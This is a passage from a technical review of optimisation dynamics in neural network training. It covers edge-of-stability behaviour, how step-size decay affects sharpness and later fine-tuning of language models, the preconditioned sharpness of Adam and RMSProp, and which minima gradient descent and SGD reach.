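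Wen and colleagues also proposed that the valley comes from differences in how predictable the next word is. The loss is flat in the corresponding directions when the next word is nearly certain, and steep when many words are possible. In their toy model, which learns the distribution of names in each city, the Hessian trace of one city's loss at the optimum is 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each name. The trace is 0.02 for a city where 99% of people share one name and the rest share another, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on such data gained more from step-size decay on the uncertain cities, but the rank correlation between gain and uncertainty was only 0.39.

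Later work supports the valley more strongly than it supports this explanation of its origin. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) repeated the line test on a language model with 160 million weights and an image classifier with 334,000. They found a valley during the constant stage and a smooth descent during the decay in both networks, so the shape isn't specific to language models. The largest Hessian eigenvalue also rose during the decay in both. This is direct evidence for the second part of the drop, because shrinking noise in a quadratic valley would not change the eigenvalue.

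Belloni and colleagues also found that the weights moved along steeper directions early in the decay than late in the constant stage. They conclude that smaller steps let training follow sharp directions that it couldn't follow before. The steeper movement is weaker evidence, because weights sliding down the walls of an unchanged valley would also move along steep directions.

The sudden drop alone doesn't require a river. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) compares the loss curves of language models with a theoretical bound for SGD on convex problems, and the bound has the same drop. Belloni and colleagues found that the gradient almost always pointed towards the final weights, as it would on a nearly convex loss. The two explanations are compatible because the valley 50x² − z is convex. But a convex bound doesn't predict which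 way the curvature will change.

Decaying the step size over a short period can also hide progress. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs with and without weight decay, which keeps the weights small and so makes each step larger relative to them. The run with weight decay finished with a higher loss than the run without it when the step size decayed over the last 10% of training, but with a lower loss when it decayed over the last 30%. The noise evidently needed longer than the short decay to die away, as it would in directions of low curvature.

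### What decay does to later fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model before using it, training it further on a smaller set of examples, often instructions with good answers. Decay lowers the pretraining loss, but several 2026 studies suggest that it also makes the model harder to fine-tune.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on web text. One version of each kept a constant step size after warm-up. The others ended at zero or at 10% of the peak, by a straight line, a cosine curve or a short final decay. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data, trying many fine-tuning step sizes for each and keeping the best. Some models also went through mid-training, an intermediate stage on selected text. The table compares the constant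 schedule with the best decaying schedule on each measure. The scores are averages over benchmarks of instruction-following, knowledge and reasoning:

| Model and training | Extra loss before fine-tuning | Score gained after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.071 | 0.3 |
| 8 billion | 0.127 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | 0.062 | 0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | 0.102 | 1.1 |
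| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | 0.055 | 1.4 |

The constant schedule gave a higher loss before fine-tuning and a better score afterwards in all six settings. The cleanest comparison is between two 8-billion-weight models that had the same constant-step pretraining and differed only in mid-training. The model trained with a constant step size during mid-training scored 2.5 points higher after fine-tuning than the one whose step size decayed to zero.

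Yano and colleagues measured sharpness as the Hessian trace, which they estimated with Hutchinson's method on the 1-billion-weight models. The trace was two to three times higher with decay than without it. Across schedules, the trace and the fine-tuned score had a correlation of −0.71, which is suggestive. But with only seven schedules, unrelated quantities would show a correlation this strong about 7% of the time.

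Springer and co-authors reported in 2025 that longer pretraining can make a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) started from this finding in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They studied five models whose developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They measured sharpness by adding small random noise to all the weights and computing the KL divergence between the predicted word probabilities before and after. For small noise, this is about half the noise variance times the trace of the Gauss-Newton part, so it is closer to Yano and colleagues' measure than to the largest eigenvalue.

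Two of the models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Apertus with 8 billion, were trained at a constant step size that then decayed. In both, the sharpness estimate stayed flat while the step size was constant and jumped when the decay began. Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned successive checkpoints for a fixed number of steps and tested them on six general tasks. With large fine-tuning steps, the drop in SmolLM3's general ability grew suddenly at the checkpoints where the decay began. The change in its internal representations during fine-tuning also grew at that point.

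A sharper model behaves as if its fine-tuning steps were longer. In their analysis of the first hundred fine-tuning steps of another model, OLMo, longer steps brought diminishing returns in loss, while the drift of the representations grew in proportion to the step length. Later checkpoints showed the same pattern at a fixed step length. Smaller fine-tuning steps should therefore prevent some of the damage, and in four models with 1 billion weights they reduced forgetting at equal training loss. The gains in the table may be modest because Yano and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning step size for each model.

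Published checkpoints are an imperfect test because later ones differ in both age and step size. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model and Its Embedding Table* (2026) repeats this caution from the 2025 work. Rofin and colleagues also acknowledge the limitation and do not claim that step-size decay causes the sharpening. SmolLM3 helps to separate the two factors, though only partly, because its sharpness stayed flat while it aged at a constant step size. The controlled runs of Yano and colleagues separate them better for sharpness, since they changed the schedule and kept the amount of training the same.

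*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adds controlled evidence about forgetting. When fine-tuned on code, models pretrained with a higher peak step size forgot less for the same amount learned, even where the higher peak had worsened the pretraining loss. Shorter decays had the same benefit in models with 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens. An optimiser that penalises sharpness directly also delayed the point at which further pretraining began to hurt. This last result is the best evidence that sharpness itself matters, because step size affects many other properties of the trained model.

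## Language-model pretraining with adaptive optimisers

The stability limits derived so far assume that every weight has the same step size η. Developers usually pretrain language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which give each weight its own step size. The limit then applies to the curvature rescaled by these step sizes, so ordinary sharpness can rise far beyond 2/η while training stays stable.

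### How the rescaling works

RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, keeps a running average ν of the squared gradient g² for each weight:

ν_new = β₂·ν + (1 − β₂)·g²

step = −η·g/√ν

The constant β₂, typically between 0.9 and 0.999, sets how slowly old gradients fade from Adam's running average of squared gradients. Weights with gradients around 1 and weights with gradients around 0.001 both move by about the learning rate η per step. Adam also replaces the gradient g with a running average of recent gradients, with constant β₁, usually 0.9. AdamW adds weight decay.

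If the averages ν stayed fixed, each weight would have a constant step size η/√ν. Multiplying each weight by ν^¼ then turns the update into plain gradient descent with step size η. This rescaling divides the Hessian entry for weights i and j by (νᵢνⱼ)^¼. The largest eigenvalue of the rescaled Hessian is the preconditioned sharpness, and RMSProp is stable while this sharpness stays below 2/η.

For example, if two weights don't affect each other and have curvatures of 100 and 1 and typical gradients of 1 and 0.001, the ordinary sharpness is 100 and comes from the first weight. The rescaled curvatures are 100 and 1,000, so the second weight limits the step size although its own curvature is low.

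Adam's limit follows from the one for Polyak momentum, (2 + 2β)/η. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, which makes the limit larger by the same factor:

(2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)·η)

With β₁ = 0.9, this limit is 38/η. The derivation holds ν fixed, but Adam updates it at every step, so the limit needed testing. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, first trained a network with ν frozen at values taken from the middle of an earlier run. Preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there, and ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising too. When full-batch Adam updated ν as usual, preconditioned sharpness levelled off at the same limit for every step size tested and for values of β₂ as low as 0.9, but ordinary sharpness kept rising.

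### Why ordinary sharpness keeps rising

Real Adam responds to oscillation differently from frozen Adam because it keeps updating ν. Over 200 steps at a small step size, Cohen and colleagues saw preconditioned sharpness cross the limit and the weights begin to oscillate, which produced large gradients. These raised ν and shortened the steps. Preconditioned sharpness then fell below the limit, although the curvature of the loss had not fallen, and the cycle began again. At a larger step size, ordinary sharpness fell as well, as in a catapult.

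A single weight with curvature a shows how the rescaling compensates for curvature. Suppose RMSProp moves the weight back and forth between x and −x. The squared gradient is always a²x², so √ν settles at a|x| and every step has length η. The jump from x to −x has length 2|x|, so |x| must be η/2, whatever the value of a. If a doubles, the gradients double, the effective step size η/√ν halves, and the weight keeps swinging over the same distance. The swing adds aη²/8 to the loss, so higher curvature raises the loss while the optimiser stays at its stability limit.

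Preconditioned sharpness can also rise when the curvature of the loss doesn't. As gradients shrink during training, ν, the moving average of their squares, shrinks too, which increases the preconditioned sharpness. This is why RMSProp reaches the edge of stability even on a quadratic, where plain gradient descent never gets there by itself. A rise in preconditioned sharpness is therefore weak evidence that the loss surface is becoming sharper.

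### Two effects in the central flow of RMSProp

Cohen and colleagues extended their central flow, the smooth path that describes the averaged course of training, from plain gradient descent to RMSProp. The equations are simplest for a version with a single ν for the whole network. While that version is at the edge, its effective step size is 2/S, the longest stable step at the current sharpness S. The averaged path is

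dw/dt = −(2/S)·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S)

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. The factor 2/S is the adaptation to curvature, and the term in ∇S steers the weights towards lower sharpness. Apart from a small term containing the gradient on the valley floor, the variance is

σ² = (β₂α + (1 − β₂)S²/4) / (½β₂|∇S|² + (1 − β₂)S²/η²)

As before, α is the rate at which gradient flow would raise sharpness. Setting β₂ to 1 gives 2α/|∇S|², the value for plain gradient descent, and setting it to 0 gives η²/4, the square of the swing found above for one weight.

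With the values used for the full-batch example (S = 200, α = 100 and |∇S|² = 2,000,000) and β₂ = 0.99, the formula gives:

| Setting of η | Variance σ² | Effective step size | Change in sharpness per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000012 | 0.01 | +0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.000040 | 0.01 | +0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.000100 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.000173 | 0.01 | −0.73 |

All four runs take steps of the same effective size at this point. A larger η only strengthens the oscillation, which reduces sharpness more. This allows larger steps later, because halving the sharpness doubles the largest stable step. Cohen and colleagues call this acceleration via regularisation. In their runs, a larger η often slowed progress at first but sped it up in the longer term.

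The table also fits their 2022 results. A wide residual network trained with Adam to a loss of 0.1 ended up sharper when η was smaller or when β₂ was smaller. A smaller β₂ lets ν respond to the oscillation faster. At the same training speed, Adam reached much sharper solutions than gradient descent with momentum.

Full RMSProp has one ν for each weight. After some time at the edge of stability, its step sizes usually settle near the set with the largest harmonic mean among all sets that keep training stable. They deviate from this set because of a second term, which slows training and fades as η grows. To test the steering effect, Cohen and colleagues removed the curvature penalty from the flow and simulated it for a residual network. The weights moved into sharper regions, the steps became shorter, and the loss fell more slowly.

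This is strong evidence for both effects in the runs studied, which used small networks, full batches and no momentum. Language-model pretraining uses large networks, mini-batches and momentum. The 2022 experiments with mini-batch Adam are closer to this setting. For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, preconditioned sharpness stayed below the limit of 38/η, and smaller batches lowered it further. In translation Transformers, it rose to the limit or just below it, and the growing step size during warm-up then pushed it down.

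### Testing the quadratic approximation in language models

With small batches, comparing an eigenvalue with 38/η isn't enough, because differences between batches can make training unstable at a lower curvature. Cai and colleagues therefore look for the step size at which a quadratic approximation of the loss breaks down. They call this the critical step size and estimate it from a saved checkpoint:

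1. Keep the checkpoint's weights, momentum and averages ν, and hold ν fixed from then on.
2. Replace the loss of each new batch by its quadratic approximation around the checkpoint.
3. Add just enough upward curvature in every direction to cancel the most negative curvature.
4. Run AdamW on this approximation for 25 or 50 steps at several multiples of the training step size, with the same batches each time.
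5. Record the smallest multiple at which the weights' rescaled distance from the checkpoint reaches 100,000.

They count a checkpoint as at the edge of stability if that multiple is between 0.9 and 1.1. In one example, the approximation was as stable as the real loss at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training step size but diverged at 1.2 times.

The boundary is this abrupt partly because of momentum. Suppose that one direction is exactly at Adam's limit at the training step size, with β₁ = 0.9 and no batch noise. Solving the momentum equations for that direction gives:

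| Multiple of the training step size | Size of the error after one more step | Size after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | × 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.1 | × 1.77 | 1.6 million |
| 1.2 | × 2.26 | 730 million |

Under plain gradient descent, the error at 1.2 times the step size would grow by only 40% per step, so a 25-step simulation is long enough to find the boundary for AdamW, at least in this simplified case.

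Cai and colleagues examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs of GPT-style models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million weights. For the three larger sizes, they tried eight peak step sizes from about 0.0003 to 0.04. At the three smallest step sizes, 54 of 90 checkpoints were at the edge. At 0.01 and above, only 12 of 90 were, and most of the others had gone past it. At a peak of 0.04, the critical step size was on average about a tenth of the actual one, and the final loss was higher.

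Going past the estimated edge isn't always harmful. For the 787-million-weight model, the training step size exceeded the critical one at 44 of 50 checkpoints in the runs with peak step sizes of 0.0025 or more, yet 0.0025 was the best peak. One likely reason is that the test holds ν, the running average of squared gradients, fixed. These runs used β₂ = 0.95, so ν depends mostly on the last 20 or so steps, fewer than the simulation covers. The real optimiser would have begun to shorten its steps as soon as the gradients grew.

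### Where the edge disappears

A large enough cut in the step size takes training away from the edge. Cai and colleagues cut the step size abruptly in the 43-million-weight model and continued to test checkpoints afterwards:

| Peak step size | Fraction kept after the cut | Later checkpoints at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.7 | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 0.7 | 7 of 36 |
| 0.0005 | 0.7 | 0 of 36 |
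| 0.002 | 0.6 | none |
| 0.002 | 0.45 | none |
| 0.002 | 0.3 | none |

In the full-batch tanh network, sharpness climbed all the way to the new threshold after a similar cut, but here it seems to have climbed only part of the way. Cutting the step size to 60% of its previous value should raise the critical multiple from about 1 to 1.67 if the curvature stays the same. The median afterwards was 1.3, which suggests that the rescaled curvature rose by roughly a quarter. The loss can therefore fall after a cut while the curvature rises, without training returning to its stability limit.

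Small batches also remove the edge. The 43-million-weight model was at the edge for much of training with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences. From step 3,600 onwards with batches of 256, no tested step size made the approximation diverge. On five data sets, Cai and colleagues located the batch size below which the edge disappears and compared it with the critical batch size, the largest batch that gives a final loss within 0.3% of the best. The two had a correlation of 0.95, though over only five points, and neither was consistently larger.

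The smaller batches also came with smaller steps, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of batch size. Going from 512 to 256 sequences reduced the step size by about 30%, which by itself raises the stability limit. The result also seems to conflict with Andreyev and Beneventano's findings on image classifiers, where batch sharpness settled at 2/η at every batch size. One possible explanation is that random errors in the gradients cause enough oscillation to keep the curvature well below the limit, as in the noisy model of self-stabilisation. Repeating the batch-size runs at a fixed step size would help separate these effects.

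### Negative curvature that persists

The Hessian at these checkpoints has negative eigenvalues, which make the quadratic approximation diverge at every step size even though the real run stays stable. The test therefore has to add upward curvature.

Cai and colleagues define the saddleness of a checkpoint as the size of its most negative curvature divided by its largest positive curvature, both after rescaling. They say training is at the edge of convexity when there is negative curvature but the saddleness is small, in practice at most 0.1. In the runs at the three smallest peak step sizes, 79 of 90 checkpoints met this condition, more than were at the edge of stability. The condition also held across batch sizes. During one set of step-size decays, the most negative curvature shrank from about −850 to between −56 and −540, and saddleness fell from 0.09 to 0.03 or less.

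Even a saddleness of 0.09 quickly ruins the quadratic approximation. If the largest positive curvature is at Adam's limit of 38/η, a negative curvature 9% as large makes the error grow by 72% per step. After 22 steps the error is more than 100,000 times its starting size. An analysis of pretraining that relies on a fixed quadratic is therefore valid for about two dozen steps at most, unless it treats the directions of negative curvature separately.

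These directions lead downhill, so moving along them may be part of how the loss falls. In the two-weight network, the negative curvature vanished once the weights had moved far enough along that direction. In the language models it persists, so either new downhill directions keep appearing or the old ones flatten slowly. Cai and colleagues didn't track individual directions, so their measurements don't show which is happening.

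The negative curvature of the full loss is harder to measure than its largest positive curvature. At one checkpoint, the Hessians of ten different batches had nearly the same top eigenvector, but their lowest eigenvectors were almost perpendicular to one another. The lowest eigenvalue of a single batch's Hessian is also, on average, lower than that of the full loss. To avoid this bias, Cai and colleagues repeatedly multiply one vector by Hessians from fresh batches, adding a trial amount of upward curvature to each Hessian. The vector grows if this amount is too small, so they can keep halving the range of possible amounts until the estimate is precise enough.

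### Critical sharpness in models of up to 7 billion weights

Both steps of that procedure require Hessian-vector products. For the matrix multiplications that dominate a Transformer, Cai and colleagues estimate that one such product takes about as much compute as nine evaluations of the loss. Critical sharpness is 2 divided by the step size at which the next update would start to raise the loss, so measuring it takes only a few loss evaluations in total. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) start from the previous estimate of that step size and double or halve it until the loss after the update crosses the current loss. They then halve the remaining interval until its ends differ by less than a sixteenth.

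They first compared critical sharpness with preconditioned sharpness in a 12-layer Transformer of about 100 million weights, trained with AdamW on about a million tokens per step. Preconditioned sharpness fell as the step size increased during warm-up, stayed at the stability limit while the step size was constant, and rose as the step size decayed at the end. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but was lower. They attribute the gap to the other directions in which each update moves.

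Momentum should widen the gap between critical sharpness and preconditioned sharpness. If a single weight is exactly at Adam's stability limit, each update moves it from x to −x, where the loss is the same. Any longer step would raise the loss, so critical sharpness is 2/η, while preconditioned sharpness is 38/η. The distance between critical sharpness and 38/η therefore doesn't measure how far a run is from instability.

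Kalra and colleagues next studied OLMo-2, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Pretraining covered 4 trillion tokens, and the step size declined slowly after a short warm-up. Mid-training continued for 50 billion tokens on a mix of mathematics, reference texts, instructions and some of the original web text, while the step size fell to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose throughout the rest of pretraining and mid-training.

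Kalra and colleagues' measurements of OLMo-2 checkpoints are good evidence that curvature along the update rises at this scale, since the procedure was the same for every checkpoint. They don't show whether OLMo-2 trained at its stability limit. The published checkpoints lacked the optimiser's averages, so Kalra and colleagues rebuilt them over 100 steps with the weights fixed, using batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones. Where batch noise dominates the gradients, the smaller batches could make √ν almost eight times too large and the rescaled curvature too small by the same factor. The step size also fell throughout, which raised the limit, so the curvature could have been following the limit or rising while staying well below it.

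The same search can measure how an update computed on one kind of text affects the loss on another. With updates from mostly mathematical text, the loss on the original web text was about ten times as sharp as the loss on the other tasks. Adding web text to the mix lowered the sharpness on web text, and the sharpness curves for the different tasks crossed when web text made up about 70% of the mix. When Kalra and colleagues trained on various mixes, about 60% web text gave the best balance between improving at mathematics and keeping general knowledge.

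### Comparing the two studies

The studies use the word "critical" for different events:

| | Cai and colleagues | Kalra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Critical step size | Smallest at which repeated updates diverge | Smallest at which the next update raises the loss |
| Loss | Quadratic approximation, new batch at each step | Actual loss |
| Directions | All, after cancelling negative curvature | Only the direction of the update |
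| Largest model | 787 million weights | 7 billion weights |

For plain gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic, the two events happen at the same step size. In general they happen at different step sizes, as the momentum example shows. The values from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly, but their trends can. The studies overlap most directly at about 100 million weights, where both sets of experiments used AdamW, similar batches and a long stretch at a constant step size. During that stretch, training was near its stability limit in both studies, which measured this by different methods.

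As the step size η decayed, Kalra and colleagues saw curvature rise, and Cai and colleagues saw the edge of stability disappear. These findings are compatible because both happen if the stability limit, which grows in proportion to 1/η, rises faster than the curvature.

Differences in the data make a closer comparison unreliable. A token that rarely appears in training has a tiny ν, so the rescaling magnifies its curvature, which can then dominate the top eigenvalue. Cai and colleagues avoided this by using a vocabulary of only 8,192 tokens and dropping test sequences with rare or heavily repeated tokens. Standard vocabularies contain many more rare tokens, so the preconditioned sharpness of models that use them may reflect a few rows of the vocabulary table instead of the whole network.

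### What remains unmeasured in larger models

Ramasinghe and colleagues tracked preconditioned sharpness in models with billions of weights. They made this practical by starting each estimate from the previous step's eigenvector. The top eigenvector changes slowly, so they needed fewer than five Hessian products per step. They found that curvature grows with depth, and they reduced instabilities by switching on some layers only after the warm-up. But they compared the eigenvalue with the full-batch limit of 38/η, which doesn't account for differences between batches.

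None of these studies includes a measurement of the critical step size under batch noise or the negative curvature of the full loss for a model with more than 787 million weights. For OLMo-2, a direct test would need the developers' own optimiser averages and batches of the original size. Recording both ordinary sharpness and ν in a large run would also help, because a rise in preconditioned sharpness could otherwise mean that the loss surface became sharper or only that the gradients became smaller.

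Results for Adam may not carry over to Muon, an optimiser that more and more developers use for pretraining. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update about equally strong in all directions the gradient covers. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version without momentum in language models of 22 million to 1 billion weights. A measure of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off near 2/η. But in the 130-million-weight runs, an average step stopped lowering the loss earlier, and successive updates were far from reversing each other. For this optimiser, a loss that hovers from step to step doesn't imply that the weights are bouncing across a valley. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares Muon with RMSProp in full-batch training and, as its title indicates, places Muon past the limit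 that holds for adaptive optimisers.

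## Many equally good minima: which one training reaches

The step size limits sharpness during training and also affects which of many equally good minima a run reaches. We can work out this effect exactly for the two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)². Its minima are the points with uv = 1, where the sharpness is u² + v², so the flattest minima have equal weights.

### Oscillation evens out the weights

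Write e = uv − 1 for the error. Gradient flow changes u at the rate −ev and v at the rate −eu, so u² and v² both change at the rate −2e·uv. Their difference, the imbalance

Δ = u² − v²

therefore stays constant. At a minimum uv is 1, which makes (u² + v²)² equal to Δ² + 4. Gradient flow thus ends at a sharpness of

√(Δ² + 4)

whatever happens on the way. Gradient descent moves the weights to u − ηev and v − ηeu. Squaring these and subtracting gives

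Δ_new = (1 − η²e²)·Δ

As long as ηe stays between −1 and 1, every step shrinks the imbalance Δ by a fraction proportional to the square of the error. In a stable run the error shrinks quickly, so Δ hardly changes. For example, with η = 0.5 the stability threshold is 4, and a run from u = 1.5, v = 0.5 ends at a sharpness of 2.80, compared with 2.83 under gradient flow.

A run that starts beside a minimum sharper than 4 can't settle there. Its error grows and flips sign at every step, and all that time the imbalance shrinks. The table follows such a run from u = 2.1, v = 0.5:

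| Step | Output uv | Loss | Imbalance Δ | Sharpness where gradient flow would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 0.001 | 4.16 | 4.62 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.010 | 4.13 | 4.59 |
| 8 | 1.37 | 0.067 | 3.92 | 4.40 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.114 | 3.59 | 4.11 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.149 | 3.38 | 3.93 |
| 14 | 1.28 | 0.040 | 2.84 | 3.47 |
| 18 | 1.07 | 0.003 | 2.72 | 3.38 |
| End | 1.00 | 0 | 2.71 | 3.37 |

The loss peaks just as the last column falls below 4. The error then shrinks, but it is still large enough to remove another fifth of the imbalance, so the run ends at a sharpness of 3.37, below the threshold. The run stops far short of the flattest minimum, whose sharpness is 2, because the imbalance can't change once the error reaches zero.

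### Deeper chains and real networks

The last column shows the destination sharpness, which is the sharpness that training would reach if it switched to infinitely small steps now and continued to the end. In *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, Kreisler, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2023) proved that the destination sharpness never rises in a chain of any number of weights, with loss ½(w₁w₂…w_D − 1)², provided that the run starts in a suitable region. One condition on that region is that the destination sharpness is at most √2 times the stability threshold.

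The proof generalises the calculation above. Gradient flow conserves the difference between the squares of any two weights, but with the weights sorted by size, a gradient descent step shrinks these differences. At a minimum of the loss, the sharpness is the sum of 1/w² over all the weights, and for a fixed product this sum is smaller when the weights are more equal. For example, the four weights 2, 1, 1 and ½ give 6.25, while four weights of 1 give 4.

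A further theorem bounds how far below the threshold a run can end. If the destination sharpness is (2 − δ)/η at some step and the loss is at most δ²/200, the final sharpness is at least (2 − 2δ)/η. The run in the table had a destination sharpness of 3.93 when it crossed the threshold, which makes δ about 0.035, so the theorem would apply only if the loss were below 0.00001, and it was 0.149. Kreisler and colleagues also found in simulations that runs that crossed the threshold with a high loss could end considerably below it. However, their four-weight chain, trained for 10,000 steps at η = 0.2, ended just under its threshold of 10.

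Their analysis also explains why the loss eventually reaches zero after oscillating. If the destination sharpness were held fixed above the threshold, the output would cycle between two or more values or behave chaotically. In actual training, the destination sharpness slowly decreases, and the output stays close to the cycle for its current value. This cycle narrows as the destination sharpness nears the threshold, then shrinks to the minimum.

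In larger models the evidence is experimental. Kreisler and colleagues first used a regression model simple enough that a formula gives the destination sharpness. Across 100 runs, about 78% of the 70,539 steps lowered it, and no step raised it by more than about 0.1% of the threshold. They then trained a fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on subsets of CIFAR-10, and computed the destination sharpness every 100 steps by following gradient flow to the end. Apart from an occasional slight increase early on, the destination sharpness fell towards 2/η from above, while the actual sharpness rose towards 2/η from below.

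These experiments show the two influences on sharpness most clearly. Gradient flow would have led these networks to much sharper solutions, but the step size prevented this. The longer the networks oscillated, the less sharp the solution that gradient flow would have reached from their current weights. Cutting the step size makes training follow gradient flow more closely, so the final sharpness is roughly the destination sharpness at the moment of the cut. The experiments used only 1,000 images, and 100 for the ResNet, because every measurement requires a complete training run.

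This picture applies to squared error. Under cross-entropy, curvature goes to zero as the margins widen, so sharpness approaches zero in every run that fits its data, whichever solution training finds. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* proves that the step size can also have no effect on which solution training reaches. Its classifier has to separate 0 from −1 and 1. Every constant step size that keeps the weights in the region containing all correct classifiers leads to the same ratio between the weights, with the class boundaries halfway between the points.

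### An upper limit on sharpness

Gradient descent with step size η can't converge to a minimum sharper than 2/η, except from a few exceptional starting points. In 2018, Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E used this stability condition to study which minima training can reach, and later work showed that with mini-batches the limit also depends on the batch size. The limit applies to points where training can stop, so sharpness can stay higher while the weights are still moving. In *The Road Taken* (2026), Lee and Lee trained a five-layer tanh network with full-batch gradient descent. They found median sharpness between 0.9 and 1.6 times 2/η, and the excess grew with the step size.

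The stability test excludes minima that are too sharp but doesn't rank the others. In the two-weight network at η = 0.5, every minimum with u between 0.52 and 1.93 is stable. Gradient descent stops at whichever of these it reaches as its error shrinks to zero.

MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proved when training does continue to the flattest minimum. They split each update into a part across the curve of minima and a part along it. The part along the curve is the push towards lower sharpness familiar from self-stabilisation, which grows with the square of the displacement across the curve. What matters is then how fast that displacement fades, and there are three possibilities:

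| Step size η | Displacement across the curve | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/(sharpness of the flattest minimum) | Fades exponentially, after a possible unstable start | At a stable minimum that isn't the flattest |
| Equal to it | Fades like 1/√t after t steps | At the flattest minimum, slowly |
| Slightly above it | Settles into a two-step cycle | Never settles, and jumps back and forth around the flattest minimum |

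By the imbalance formula, the fraction of the imbalance that survives training is the product of the factors 1 − η²e² over all steps. This product stays above zero if the squared errors have a finite sum and goes to zero if their sum is infinite. If the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the sum is finite and some imbalance remains. In the two-weight network at η = 1, where the flattest minimum is exactly at the threshold, e² shrinks like 1/(2t), which has an infinite sum. The imbalance therefore goes to zero, and the sharpness approaches 2, exceeding it by about 1/(2t).

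In practice almost every step size that lets training converge falls in the first row. MacDonald and colleagues proved their theorems only for runs that start close to the minima, on problems with one training example and one output. They also assumed that the sharpness along the minima has a single lowest point nearby. They proved that this is true for chains of weights and suspect that it holds more generally, but nobody has shown it for ordinary networks.

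### Noise that leads to sharper minima

Mini-batch noise also affects which minimum training reaches. With noisy labels, no weight setting fits every example, and at a minimum the gradients of single examples cancel only on average. For small steps, SGD approximately lowers the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of a batch's gradient. Among minima with equal loss, it therefore tends to move towards those with the smallest batch gradients. Xu and colleagues proved in February 2026 that in deep linear networks these are also the flattest minima only when the label noise is equally strong in every output, though the two are often assumed to be the same.

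A small case shows how they come apart. A two-layer linear network has two whitened inputs and two outputs, and each output should reproduce one input. The label noise has standard deviation 1 in the first output and σ in the second. Path one has an output weight p and an input weight 1/p, and path two has q and 1/q, so the network computes the right answer for any p and q. For this network the average squared gradient of one example is

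(1 + σ²)·(1/p² + 1/q²) + 2·(p² + σ²q²)

The errors in both outputs act on the output weights, in proportion to the size of the signals coming through the input weights. Each output's error also travels back through its own output weight to the input layer. If the second output is quiet, little noise travels back through q, so SGD can raise q and lower 1/q at almost no cost. The sum is smallest at q⁴ = (1 + σ²)/(2σ²) and p⁴ = (1 + σ²)/2. At that point the sharpness is q² + 1/p²:

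| Noise σ in the second output | Output weight q | Hessian trace | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 18.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 8.41 | 145.7 | 72.1 |

All four solutions compute the same function, and the flattest one is always available. SGD drifts to the flattest solution when the noise is equal, but to one 36 times as sharp when the noise is very unequal.

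Xu and colleagues also tested whether the noise causes the rise. In a linear network with uneven noise, sharpness rose under SGD and stopped rising when they switched to full-batch descent mid-run. This separates the effect from progressive sharpening, which also occurs under full-batch training and gradient flow. In fully connected, recurrent and Transformer networks, for both regression and classification, the Hessian trace at the end of training was higher when the noise was less even. The trace levelled off when the noise was extremely uneven, which they attribute to runs too short to reach the sharpest solutions.

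Their result also implies that a rise or fall in sharpness during one run doesn't reveal whether the optimiser favours flat or sharp minima, although people often judge it that way. In their model, the final trace depends on the data and the depth but not on the starting weights, so sharpness has to rise in a run that starts flatter than the final solution and fall in one that starts sharper.

The theory holds in the limit of small steps, so it doesn't include the stability limit. In the last row of the table, full-batch descent would be unstable at any step size above 0.028, and a larger step would presumably stop the drift before it got that far. Xu and colleagues say very large steps might suppress the sharpening. They also suggest that language data may cause this kind of drift, because the next word is nearly certain in some contexts and highly uncertain in others. Their experiments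 with controlled label noise don't test this conjecture.

### Low norm against low sharpness

In the two-weight network, u² + v² is both the sharpness of a minimum and the squared norm (length) of its weights, so flatter minima also have smaller norms. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) show that in other networks the flattest solution and the smallest-norm solution can differ, and that the step size determines which one training favors.

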